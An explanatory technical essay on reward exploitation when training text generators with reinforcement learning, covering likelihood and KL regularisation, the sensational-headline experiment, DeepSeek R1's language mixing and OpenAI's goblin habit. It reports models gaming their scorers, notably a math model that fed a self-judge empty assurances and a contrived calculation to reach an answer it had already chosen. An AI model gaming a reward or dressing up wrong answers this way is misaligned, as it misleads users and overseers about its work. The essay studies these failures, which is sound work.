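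Suppose a scorer gives its highest marks to texts with three particular phrases, and the generator uses each phrase independently in 1% of its texts. All three then appear together in only one text in a million. But if each phrase also raises the score a little by itself, training can reinforce each one separately, starting from the one text in a hundred that contains it. Once each phrase is in half the output, one text in eight contains all three. Training is much less likely to find an exploit that earns no reward until it is complete. This may partly explain why ordinary training in the experiments of Bukharin and colleagues missed flaws that a dedicated attack found.

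Sharing parameters across prompts also favours exploits that work on any prompt. Every prompt in the batch reinforces a stock phrase that raises the score everywhere, while a good answer to a question about rainfall is reinforced only by that question or similar ones.

### Why readability suffers

A scorer for one quality, such as Xu and colleagues' classifier for sensational headlines, is unlikely to learn to penalize broken sentences if its training data contain few of them. Readability then depends on something else, such as the starting model's tendencies or an extra term in the objective. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use the established term "degeneration" for output that raises the average reward but loses coherence and fluency. They note that researchers often attribute this to the generator's distance from the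 pretrained model, and that many have therefore tried to keep the two close.

A scorer's indifference to grammar would not be enough to cause the decline in readability. If broken and fluent texts gained probability equally on average, the covariance in the Price equation would be zero and readability would not change. Two things probably cause the decline. First, fluency restricts which words can follow which, so the highest-scoring text is unlikely to be fluent. In a ten-word headline, every word that serves only the grammar takes a place that could have gone to a high-scoring word. Second, noisy updates based on a few samples damage unrelated text through the shared parameters, and an indifferent scorer provides no signal to repair the damage.

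The damage takes a few common forms. Pang and colleagues found repetition and truncated summaries, Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run produced near-empty openings, and Yan and colleagues' translator produced stock sentences. Training leads to repetition especially easily because language models already tend to repeat themselves, and a scorer that rewards a word may reward several copies of it more.

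Some scorers reward padding instead. Wang and colleagues give long-winded answers, excessive politeness and heavy formatting as examples, and argue that a generator can produce these features more easily than it can improve its reasoning. Such text is usually grammatical, and large pretrained generators seem to drift toward it more often than toward incoherent text.

### A judge that approves of confidence

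A recent experiment shows the whole process with a language model as the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The reward for each solution was the log probability that the judge assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" In the main experiment, the judge was the generator itself, with its current parameters.

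At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as in training with the correct answers. The researchers continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply.

The solutions had become formulaic. Many repeated the final answer over and over or included empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". One problem asked how much more food a customer with a $15 order must add to reach an $18 minimum. The correct answer was $3. The generator gave "12" before doing any work, incorrectly totaled the order at $18, and then wrote "18 − 18 + 12 = 12" to reach the number it had already given. Each sentence is readable, but together they no longer form an argument for the answer.

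Averaging the rewards from four judges smoothed the reward curve but did not prevent the collapse. The generator found patterns that most of the judges rewarded. Bukharin and colleagues, by contrast, found that their bad texts mostly failed to transfer between scorers. This may be because their attack looked for texts on which two scorers disagreed, whereas training on an average selects for errors that the judges share.

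Giving the judge the correct answer for a small share of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the judge's prompts included the answer, and fell only slightly when 1% did. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose that empty assurances raise the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 on an ordinary problem. The reward rises by about 0.1. If the judge detects that the answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0001, the reward is −9.2. Even if this happens on only 1% of prompts, it lowers the average reward by about 0.09, which nearly cancels the gain. A reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection would not penalize rare rejections so heavily.

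The result comes from one small generator and one set of easy problems with whole-number answers, so the 1% figure may not hold for other generators or problems. A scorer that has the correct answer can still make errors, as Zhao and colleagues showed with near-empty responses.

### When nothing rewards the form

Text can also become unreadable when the reward contains no error for the generator to exploit. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. The agents learned first from human dialogues and then by reinforcement learning, in which each agent's reward was the value of the items it obtained. When the researchers updated both agents during reinforcement learning, the agents' language diverged from human English.

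The reward here was a count of points, so there was no learned scorer to mislead. But when two agents are trained together, their messages only need to be intelligible to each other, so they can turn into a private code without lowering either agent's reward. Lewis and colleagues kept one agent fixed, so the other had to remain intelligible to a partner trained on human dialogue. They also kept giving the learning agent occasional likelihood updates on the human data.

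Reasoning models have brought the same problem back on a larger scale. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, using fixed rules to reward correct answers and reasoning placed inside the required tags. The company avoided learned scorers for reasoning because it had seen generators exploit them in large-scale training. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

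The training included a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the generator every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the run. The penalty therefore slowed the drift within each 400-step stretch but did not keep the model close to its original language.

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. It tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency steadily deteriorated during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same but slightly lowered coding scores, so it is unclear whether mixing languages was a harmless side effect or slightly helped the model.

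*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that reasoning drifts back to the language that dominated pretraining as reinforcement learning proceeds, which severely reduces performance in languages with little training data. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept to the language of the question in English and Chinese but not in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. That model learned by imitating R1's output, so its lapses are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Still, if a model gets more answers right when it reasons in English than in Swahili, a reward for correct answers would favor English.

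R1's training also showed ordinary reward exploitation. In a later stage, DeepSeek used a learned scorer for helpfulness and found that the scorer's reward could keep rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. It therefore used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

A developer can often tell the two problems apart by rewriting an odd text in plain language with the same content and scoring both versions. If the odd version scores higher, the scorer is rewarding the oddness and needs fixing. If the scores are equal, the form has probably decayed because nothing rewarded it, and measuring the same quality more accurately would not help. The objective then needs something that preserves the form directly, such as DeepSeek's language reward or a likelihood term.

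### The goblins

OpenAI made a similar comparison in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which investigated its models' habit of using creatures such as goblins and gremlins in metaphors. It reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. By GPT-5.4 the habit was more noticeable and was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

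The instructions for the personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher.

The trainers had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions, as one would expect from shared parameters. OpenAI also describes a second route, in which developers reuse the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforces the habit by imitation. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Other overused creatures included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

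OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it also had the habit of mentioning goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction against it in its coding tool, Codex. The company has not published a training run that differs only in the reward, which would be the most direct test of its explanation. The habit was hard to catch because the sentences remained fluent, one goblin in an answer looks like a joke, and no standard evaluation counted them.

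## How the likelihood term restrains the generator, and where it stops working

A likelihood term keeps the generator learning from human-written text while reinforcement learning changes it. In its usual form, the trainer adds the two losses in fixed proportions:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{ML}}$$

The mixing weight λ ranges from 0, which gives ordinary likelihood training, to 1, which gives reinforcement learning alone.

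An early version comes from machine translation. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu and colleagues (2016) trained a translator on likelihood until it converged, then continued with a mixture of likelihood and reward. They said they used the mixture to stabilise training. The reward was GLEU, a relative of BLEU designed for single sentences. It is the smaller of two shares, the share of the output's short word sequences that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's that occur in the output. They gave the reward a weight of 1 and the likelihood objective a weight of 0.017, which is equivalent to a λ of about 0.983 because scaling the whole objective changes only the size of the training steps.

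Paulus and colleagues applied the idea to summarisation and gave it a second purpose, readability. They argued that ROUGE measures overlap with a reference, while a language model's probabilities better measure whether text reads naturally. The likelihood loss trains the generator as a language model conditioned on the article, so they expected it to keep the summaries natural while the reward raised ROUGE. They set λ to 0.9984.

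### One update

In the earlier example, the reference is "rain delays match" and the generator samples "rain stops play", which scores 0.3 above the baseline. Both losses raise the probability of "rain" as the first word, but for the second word the likelihood loss raises the probability of "delays" and the reward loss raises that of "stops". Each loss changes a word's raw score by a weight multiplied by the difference between the word's target and its current probability. The target is 1 for the word whose probability that loss raises and 0 for every other word. With λ = 0.9, the weight is 0.1 for the likelihood loss and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the reward loss.

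| Word after "rain" | Current probability | Change from likelihood | Change from reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delays | 0.25 | +0.075 | −0.068 | +0.008 |
| stops | 0.15 | −0.015 | +0.230 | +0.215 |
| message | 0.01 | −0.001 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| all others together | 0.59 | −0.059 | −0.159 | −0.218 |

Apart from rounding, each column of changes adds up to zero because the probabilities must sum to 1. The probability of the reference word "delays" barely rises, because the update for "stops" cancels most of the increase from the likelihood loss.

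Suppose the generator instead samples "rain message message", and the scorer wrongly gives it 0.99 against a baseline of 0.6. The reward raises the score of "message" by 0.347, and the likelihood term lowers it by 0.001. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the generator begins a text with "rain message" only once in 200 samples, whereas the likelihood term acts at every update. Averaged over samples, the reward raises the score by about 0.0017, which is still about 1.7 times as much as the likelihood term lowers it. The likelihood term lowers a nonsense word's score in proportion to the word's current probability, so it has little effect while the word is rare.

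Some trainers alternate the two updates instead of adding the losses. Pang and colleagues list this among the common ways of keeping a generator near its likelihood solution, and Lewis and colleagues trained their negotiating agents this way. If the steps are small, alternating has nearly the same effect as mixing the losses. Four reward updates for every likelihood update, at the same learning rate, correspond to λ = 0.8. Alternation also lets the trainer choose a separate learning rate and batch size for each loss. But if each loss has its own adaptive optimiser, which rescales updates by the typical size of recent gradients, multiplying a loss by a constant has almost no effect, and the balance depends only on the learning rates and the number of updates.

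### Why the same λ can mean different things

The ratio (1 − λ)/λ is easier to interpret than λ. It gives the weight on likelihood for each unit of weight on reward.

| Work | Reward | λ | (1 − λ)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | ROUGE-L | 0.9984 | 0.0016 |
| Wu and colleagues | GLEU | 0.983 | 0.017 |
| Xu and colleagues | ROUGE-L | 0.95 | 0.053 |
| Xu and colleagues | Sensationalism classifier | 0.5 | 1 |

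Paulus and colleagues describe their weight as a scaling factor that compensates for the different magnitudes of the two losses, and those magnitudes depend on several conventions. So although the ratio varies by a factor of more than 600, the last generator was not necessarily restrained 600 times as strongly as the first.

The balance between the two losses depends partly on whether the trainer sums or averages the token losses. Paulus and colleagues sum them, while Xu and colleagues average both losses. If the sample and the reference are equally long, averaging both leaves the balance unchanged. If a trainer averages only the likelihood loss, that loss is divided by 50 for a 50-token reference, and a nominal λ of 0.95 acts like 0.999.

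The scale of the reward matters just as much. Scoring from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 has the same effect as raising λ from 0.5 to 0.99. GRPO has a similar effect because it divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores in a group, so a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies them by ten.

Even with these conventions fixed, the best weight depends on the scorer. In *Neural Text Generation with Artificial Negative Examples*, Shirai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) used deliberately damaged human sentences to train one scorer to detect needless repetition and another to detect missing words. They tried 11 weights for each scorer. For image captions, the best λ was 0.995 on both datasets with the repetition scorer, but 0.9 and 0.95 with the missing-word scorer. (They put the weight on the likelihood, so they report 0.005, 0.1 and 0.05.) The best settings for the missing-word scorer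 therefore gave likelihood 10 to 22 times as much weight relative to reward as those for the repetition scorer.

Shirai and colleagues suggest that the generator could rely more on the repetition scorer, which was about 99% accurate on captions from the development data, compared with 82 to 87% for the other scorer. The explanation is plausible, although held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how a scorer behaves under optimisation.

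A trainer also needs a way to choose λ. Picking the value that gives the highest reward favours exploitation, because reward usually rises as likelihood falls. Pang and colleagues point out that the choice requires a second automatic measure of quality, which may be hard to find. If a reliable one existed, it would often have been a better reward to train on.

### The likelihood term as a forward KL divergence

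Let $h(y)$ be the probability that a person writes text $y$ for a given source, and $p(y)$ the probability that the generator writes it. The average likelihood loss over human text is $-\sum_y h(y) \log p(y)$. The KL divergence from human text to the generator, which measures how badly $p$ fits data drawn from $h$, is

$$\text{KL}(h \,\|\, p) = \sum_y h(y) \log \frac{h(y)}{p(y)} = -\sum_y h(y) \log p(y) - H(h)$$

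Here $H(h)$ is the entropy of human text, which does not depend on the generator, so minimising the likelihood loss is the same as minimising this divergence. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* makes the same point about supervised fine-tuning. Researchers call this direction the forward KL. The usual KL penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the generator's own samples.

The forward divergence rises when the generator stops writing kinds of headlines that people write. Suppose one kind makes up 1% of human headlines. If the generator writes it half as often as people do, and writes all other headlines slightly more often to compensate, the divergence rises by about 0.002. If the generator writes it a thousandth as often, the divergence rises by about 0.06, and it grows without limit as the probability of that kind approaches zero.

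The formula has no term for text that people never write, so it penalizes nonsense only for the probability taken from human text. If nonsense takes a share $e$ of the output, evenly from all human text, the divergence rises by $-\log(1-e)$. That is 0.01 for a 1% share, 0.69 for 50% and 2.3 for 90%. The increase is the same whether the nonsense is slightly awkward or a string of random characters.

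*ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of the KL divergence while training language models with a reverse-KL penalty, and found that a stronger penalty reduced the reverse KL drastically but the forward KL much more slowly. It attributes this to the generator keeping to a few kinds of text to which the reference model assigns high probability and dropping the others. A small reverse KL therefore does not guarantee that the generator still produces the range of text it used to.

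However, the likelihood term protects only the kind of text in its own dataset. Lambert describes how likelihood training on a new task can fit the generator to the new data while moving probability away from older abilities. A term computed on news headlines trains the generator to keep writing headlines, but does not directly train it to keep answering questions.

### The optimum for an unrestricted generator

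A simplified case shows how much protection a given λ can provide. Let the generator set the probability of each text separately, and let training continue until the objective cannot improve. The generator then maximises

$$\lambda \sum_y p(y)\, r(y) + (1-\lambda) \sum_y h(y) \log p(y)$$

subject to its probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one text to another brings no gain, so every text that the generator writes must have the same marginal value, μ:

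$$\lambda\, r(y) + (1-\lambda) \frac{h(y)}{p(y)} = \mu$$

Solving for $p(y)$ gives

$$p(y) = \frac{(1-\lambda)\, h(y)}{\mu - \lambda\, r(y)}$$

where μ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Texts with higher scores have smaller denominators, so the generator writes them more often than people do.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, published the same formula in a study of the game-playing program AlphaZero. They used the program's initial estimate of which moves are promising in place of human text. They also proved upper and lower bounds on μ, so a simple search between those bounds can find it. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) interprets the optimum as the point where the sum of reward and a bonus is equal for every option. The bonus grows as an option becomes rarer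 relative to its starting probability. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) treats the forward KL as one of a wider family of penalties for language models.

If people never write a text $y$, then $h(y)$ is zero and the marginal value of $y$ is $\lambda r(y)$. The optimum excludes $y$ only if this value is no greater than μ, although the formula seems to give $y$ zero probability in every case. Grill and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every option has some initial probability.

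The following example is an illustration with invented scores. All human text scores $r$, and an exploit that never occurs in human text scores $r + g$. If the exploit takes a share $e$ of the output, the objective changes by

$$\lambda g e + (1-\lambda)\log(1-e)$$

The first term is the reward gained and the second is the cost of making human text less probable. At $e = 0$ the slope is $\lambda g - (1-\lambda)$. As long as $\lambda g$ is below $1-\lambda$, the best share for the exploit is zero. Above that point, the slope reaches zero at

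$$e = 1 - \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda g}$$

| λ | Exploit's share if it leads by 0.1 | Exploit's share if it leads by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.67 | 0% | about 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 47% | 89% |
| 0.9984 | 98% | 99.7% |

With a lead of 0.5, the threshold is λ = 2/3. The likelihood term fully prevents the exploit below this threshold, but its protection disappears quickly above it. At λ = 0.5, the exploit would succeed only with a lead of more than 1, which is impossible if scores lie between 0 and 1. To remove unnatural phrases, Xu and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 for their sensationalism reward. Their result is consistent with the formula but does not confirm it, because a real generator violates most of the formula's assumptions.

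In *Asymmetry of the Relative Entropy in the Regularization of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula for general probability distributions and conclude that the optimum never leaves the support of the reference distribution. Here that conclusion, which would give the exploit zero probability, holds only up to the threshold. In the example, at λ = 0.95 and $g$ = 0.5, giving the exploit 89% of the output raises weighted reward by 0.425 and lowers weighted likelihood by only 0.113, so staying with human text cannot be optimal.

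The same threshold appears in the training updates. On average, an exact gradient step changes the exploit's raw score in proportion to

$$e\,\big[\lambda g(1-e) - (1-\lambda)\big]$$

Below the threshold, the bracket is negative and the exploit shrinks. Above it, the exploit grows, but its lead over the average, $g(1-e)$, shrinks as it makes up more of the output. Growth stops when this lead no longer outweighs the likelihood term. At λ = 0.95 and a lead of 0.5, the likelihood term slows the exploit's early growth by only about 11%.

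At λ = 1, the likelihood term no longer restrains the generator. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the optimal generator then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect scorer and perfect exploration, so the likelihood term also preserves variety.

Researchers often call the forward KL "mass-covering", because it pushes a model to cover everything in the data, and the reverse KL "mode-seeking". These labels can mislead once the objective includes a reward. In the table, the generator at λ = 0.95 still covers all human text, but that text makes up only 11% of its output. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that the direction of the KL determines the family of possible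 optima, while coverage depends mainly on other factors such as the strength of the regularisation. In the conference version, they add that weak regularisation tends to produce concentrated optima for both directions of the KL.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result about reasoning models that settle on one way of solving problems. With a fixed KL penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best-scoring strategy once that strategy's lead, divided by the penalty's weight, passes a finite threshold. In the example above, the corresponding quantity is $\lambda g/(1-\lambda)$, and the exploit gets at least 99% of the output when this quantity reaches 100. So whatever the fixed weight, an exploit with a large enough lead will take nearly all the output. Bounded scores limit the lead, but the reward models trained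 on human comparisons have no such bound.

Two changes to the example make it more realistic. First, people may occasionally write the exploit themselves. If it occurs in one human text in 1,000 and leads by 0.5, its share of the generator's output is about 2 in 1,000 at λ = 0.5, 4 in 1,000 at λ = 0.6 and 12 in 1,000 at λ = 0.65. The likelihood term does not eliminate a rare exploit, and the generator amplifies it severely near the threshold.

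Second, human texts differ in their scores, which helps. If half of them score 0.1 and half 0.9, and the exploit scores 1, the exploit's average lead is still 0.5, but the threshold rises from λ = 0.67 to 0.85. The generator can get most of the available reward by writing more of the high-scoring human texts, so the exploit adds little. A likelihood term should therefore work better when the references include good examples of what the scorer rewards.

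### Where training does better than the formula

The formula describes where an unlimited search ends, but trainers stop long before that. They usually start from a generator trained on likelihood, in which exploits are rare and spread slowly. Wu and colleagues stopped the second stage when BLEU on development data no longer improved, and Shirai and colleagues ran theirs for 20,000 iterations. Either choice can end training before an exploit spreads. Xu and colleagues stopped when the sensationalism score no longer rose on validation data, which gives less protection because an exploit raises that score.

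An exploit that the generator never samples contributes nothing to the reward update, however large its share of the optimum. In that case, a weak likelihood term may be enough, since it only has to repair incidental damage to the generator's grammar. Shared parameters help with this repair, because raising the probability of "match" after "rain delays" also strengthens patterns the generator uses in other sentences, including ones no person has written. This may explain why a weight as small as 0.0016 can be useful even though the formula would give almost all the probability to a strong exploit.

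The example changes with a reference-based reward such as ROUGE. As Xu and colleagues note, the reference scores 1 against itself, so no exploit can score higher. For an article in the training data, reproducing the reference minimises both losses, so an unrestricted generator would do so at any λ.

On a new article, the generator has no access to the reference, so it can only write text that is likely to overlap with what a person might have written. A careful human summary may share few words with another person's equally good summary of the same article, while a string of likely words may overlap moderately with both. The string can then have the higher expected score, so exploitation becomes possible again. The reference limits how far an exploit can outscore human text but does not prevent it from doing so. The ROUGE-only summariser of Paulus and colleagues, for example, ended some of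 its summaries in fragments.

### Where training does worse

Because of teacher forcing, the likelihood loss applies only to contexts from human text. It lowers the probability of "message" after "rain" if the reference continues differently, but it contains no direct term for what follows "rain message". Once the generator has written that phrase, only the reward acts on the next word, and the likelihood loss is the same whether a sensible clause or gibberish follows.

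This would not matter for an unrestricted generator below the threshold, since it would never write "rain message". Real generators do make such slips, and the reward can then shape everything that follows without restraint. Longer texts are more likely to contain a slip. If a generator had a 0.5% chance per token of leaving the contexts that its references cover, about 5% of ten-token headlines and 92% of 500-token answers would leave them. These figures probably overstate the danger, because what the generator learns from human contexts partly carries over to similar ones.

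Paulus and colleagues narrowed the gap somewhat in their likelihood training. At each position, they replaced the preceding reference word with the generator's own word 25% of the time, but still trained the generator to predict the next reference word. This trained it to return to the reference after its own choices. The obvious flaw is that the next reference word may no longer fit. For example, if the generator's word "stops" replaces "delays" in "rain delays match", whether "match" is still a good continuation depends on the sentence.

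The way developers select the final text can also undo the protection. The formula applies to random samples, but Paulus and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Shirai and colleagues all used beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete text it finds. In the example with a lead of 0.5, λ = 0.68 gives the exploit about 6% of the probability, which would be only a nuisance with random sampling. But the other 94% may be spread over thousands of good headlines, none with more than 2%. If the exploit is a single text, it is then the most probable text, and beam search may return it nearly every time.

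The likelihood solution also has faults. Pang and colleagues note that generators trained on likelihood often give high probability to repetitive text and to translations that are far too short. Pulling a generator back towards that solution will not correct these faults, and where the scorer also favours such text, the two losses reinforce them.

### When the references lack the wanted quality

The likelihood term discourages departures from human text even when they are improvements rather than exploits. Xu and colleagues wanted sensational headlines, but many of their reference headlines were plain. On those, the likelihood loss trains the generator to write plain headlines while the reward pushes it toward sensational ones. Raising the weight on likelihood makes the output more natural but less sensational.

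The formula treats both kinds of departure from human text alike. An excellent headline that people never write has $h(y) = 0$, just as the exploit does, and needs the same score lead to enter the optimum. All the probability outside human text goes to whichever of the two scores higher. If that is the exploit, no fixed λ can give the excellent headline any probability while giving the exploit none, and only a better scorer can reverse their order.

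The conflict is milder when some of the references already have the wanted quality. Suppose 10% of them are sensational and score 0.5 higher than the rest. At λ = 0.6, the optimum raises the sensational share to 23%. An exploit that people never write still gets no probability unless it scores more than 0.78 above the plain headlines. The mixed objective is therefore fairly good at making a generator write more of what people already write, but poor at making it write something new.

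Pang and colleagues describe several tasks in which the generator needs to produce something new. When they summarised groups of articles, reference summaries were scarce, but a decent faithfulness classifier could in principle recognise good summaries that nobody had written. Story writing, changing a text's style and programming can have the same difficulty. Judging an answer is often easier than supplying one, and a strong likelihood term gives up part of that advantage by keeping the generator close to a small or mediocre set of examples.

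A fixed λ also strikes the same balance between likelihood and reward for every reference, whether or not it has the wanted quality. A headline that is both sensational and fluent is worth imitating, but the generator can learn mainly fluency from a plain one. Xu and colleagues therefore set the weight for each training headline according to that headline's score.

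## The sensational headline experiment

Setting the weight by each headline's score only works if the scorer can tell sensational headlines from plain ones. Xu and colleagues trained their scorer on about 170,000 Tencent News headlines that drew many comments, which they labelled sensational, and a similar number written by a summarisation model, which they labelled plain. They expected a summariser to keep an article's facts but drop the hook. In one example, a headline beginning "One trip to earn 100 thousand?" becomes a plain statement that China Railway is opening two express lines.

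### What the scorer learned

The scorer is a one-layer convolutional network. Each filter responds to particular patterns in one, three or five consecutive words. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response in the headline, and a final layer combines these responses into a score between 0 and 1. Because the filters are short and the network discards the position of each match, the score can hardly reflect whether the beginning and end of a headline belong together.

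To test the scorer, Xu and colleagues had 11 people label 100 human-written headlines. The majority called 52 of them sensational, and the scorer agreed with the majority on 65 of the 100. With so few headlines, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 56% and 74%. They also tried a scorer trained to distinguish headlines with at least 28 comments from those with fewer than five. It reached 60%, but a gap of five headlines is weak evidence of which scorer is better.

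The file name of the saved scorer on Xu and colleagues' code page contains the number 0.958, which they do not explain. If it is the accuracy on held-out data from the scorer's own dataset, the scorer separated the two classes far better than it recognised what people find sensational. In that case, it must have used some other difference between the classes, and there were at least two.

One is that people wrote the sensational class and a machine wrote the plain class. A network of this kind can detect that difference. Xu and Fung (2019), in *A novel repetition normalized adversarial reward for headline generation*, trained one with the same filter widths to separate real New York Times headlines from generated ones, and it was right about 70% of the time. (Their network also took the article as input.)

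The other difference is the source. The summariser was trained on LCSTS, a collection of posts and headlines from the microblogging site Sina Weibo, so its output probably resembled Weibo headlines more than Tencent ones. This seems to have affected the scores, because a scorer that had learned only to recognise human writing would have scored the human-written headlines in LCSTS highly. Those headlines averaged only 0.239, and about 80% of them scored below 0.5, although people called about half of the test headlines from the same collection sensational.

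Xu and colleagues concede that the scorer could have learned to classify domains. They argue that the generator could not exploit this, because a headline has to stay in the same domain as its article. This argument is only partly convincing, because the scorer sees only the headline, so the reward does not depend on whether the headline matches the article. A generator could also copy the punctuation or stock phrases of Tencent headlines without changing the subject.

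The headline that scored 0.99996 begins normally, with "Ten design principles for wearable devices", and only its ending is nonsense. The high score isn't very surprising, because the network's design allows a few short fragments to produce strong responses regardless of the text between them. The summariser's headlines also probably contained little such nonsense for the scorer to learn from.

Xu and colleagues call their reward noisier and more "fragile" than ROUGE-L, because a higher ROUGE-L score at least means more overlap with a real headline, while a learned scorer can give unnatural text a high score. ROUGE-L can also reward nonsense. Xu and Fung show that it gave "benson to the for ford" a score of 0.358, because "benson" and "for" occur in the same order in the human headline. But that is still far below the 1 that the human headline would get, whereas the sensationalism scorer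 gave nonsense almost the highest score possible.

### Weighting each headline by its score

Xu and colleagues call their method auto-tuned reinforcement learning. The scorer grades the human headline $y^*$ for each training article, and this score becomes the weight on the likelihood term. The reward gets the remainder:

$$L = \big(1 - r(y^*)\big)\, L_{\text{RL}} + r(y^*)\, L_{\text{ML}}$$

The mixing weight λ is $1 - r(y^*)$, so it differs from one article to the next. If the human headline is already sensational, the generator mostly imitates it. If the headline is plain, the generator mostly follows the reward, which reduces the conflict between the two losses.

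The example uses one human headline that scores 0.9 and another that scores 0.1. The last row of the table applies the previous section's formula for an unrestricted generator and assumes there is an exploit that scores 1 but that people never write.

| | Sensational headline | Plain headline |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the human headline | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight on likelihood | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight on reward (λ) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
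| Likelihood weight per unit of reward weight | 9 | 0.11 |
| Exploit's share at the optimum | 0% | 88% |

For the plain headline, the exploit outscores the human headline by 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the likelihood term that should limit it has almost no weight. If the human headline scores $s$, the exploit's lead and λ both equal $1-s$, so the exploit enters the optimum when $(1-s)^2 > s$, which is true for any $s$ below about 0.38.

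Over the full dataset, the average weight was 0.239 on likelihood and 0.761 on reward. From these averages, we can estimate the effect of a stock phrase that the scorer wrongly rates highly on every article. The average of $(1-s)^2$ is at least $0.761^2 = 0.58$, well above 0.239, so using the phrase would improve the training objective. At the optimum, the phrase would make up at least 59% of the output. By the same formula, a fixed λ of 0.5 would eliminate it.

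When Xu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, the generator again produced unnatural phrases, though only "a few", perhaps because a real training run stops long before the optimum. They blamed the high share of reinforcement learning, which arose because a great many human headlines scored close to zero. They then trained only on headlines scoring above 0.1 and say this worked very well, but they give no count of unnatural phrases before and after. For a headline just above the cut-off, reward still has nearly nine times the weight of likelihood, so the filter removes the examples most open to reward exploitation but leaves others that are unsafe by the formula.

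The method makes no sense with a reward such as ROUGE, because every human headline scores 1 against itself and the likelihood term would therefore get all the weight.

### What people thought of the headlines

For the human evaluation, Xu and colleagues picked 50 test articles at random and collected a headline for each from every model, plus the original human headline. Ten annotators answered yes or no when asked if each headline was sensational, and in a separate task ten answered whether it was fluent. The annotators did not know which model had produced which headline. Each figure below is the share of "yes" answers.

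| Training | Sensational | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 42.6% | 80% |
| Likelihood only, using just the headlines scoring above 0.5 | 40.2% | 59% |
| Likelihood, then more likelihood on headlines above 0.1 | 47.6% | 75.6% |
| Likelihood, then more likelihood on headlines above 0.5 | 47.8% | 71.4% |
| ROUGE-L reward, λ = 0.95 | 45.2% | 80% |
| Sensationalism reward, λ = 0.5 | 51.8% | 79.4% |
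| Sensationalism reward, auto-tuned λ | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| (Human headlines) | 57.8% | 80.6% |

The auto-tuned generator scored 18.2 points higher on sensationalism than the likelihood baseline and slightly higher than the human headlines. A generator with extra likelihood training on the same filtered data, the headlines scoring above 0.1, but no reward reached only 47.6%. The reward therefore raised sensationalism more than filtering the examples did alone, even though it came from a scorer with 65% accuracy.

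The advantage over the fixed weight is less certain. Xu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 from a chi-square test, which treats all 500 answers per model as independent. But there are ten answers about each of 50 headlines, and people tend to agree about a headline. If the correlation between answers about the same headline were 0.2, the standard error of the difference would grow from 3.1 to 5.2 points. The 9-point lead would then not be significant by the usual standard, although comparing the models article by article might recover some precision. The 18-point lead would still be clearly significant.

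The two generators with the sensationalism reward got 397 positive answers out of 500 for fluency, compared with 400 for the likelihood baseline. The annotators rejected even human headlines about a fifth of the time, so fluency was a rather imprecise measure. It could still detect serious damage, since the generator trained on a small part of the data scored 59%. But one broken headline in 50 would lower the score by at most two percentage points, so a rare exploit could go unnoticed.

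Oddly, the extra training on likelihood alone gave lower fluency (75.6% and 71.4%) than the training that included the reward. The differences may be noise, but they are a reason not to assume that the likelihood loss protects fluency no matter which headlines it uses.

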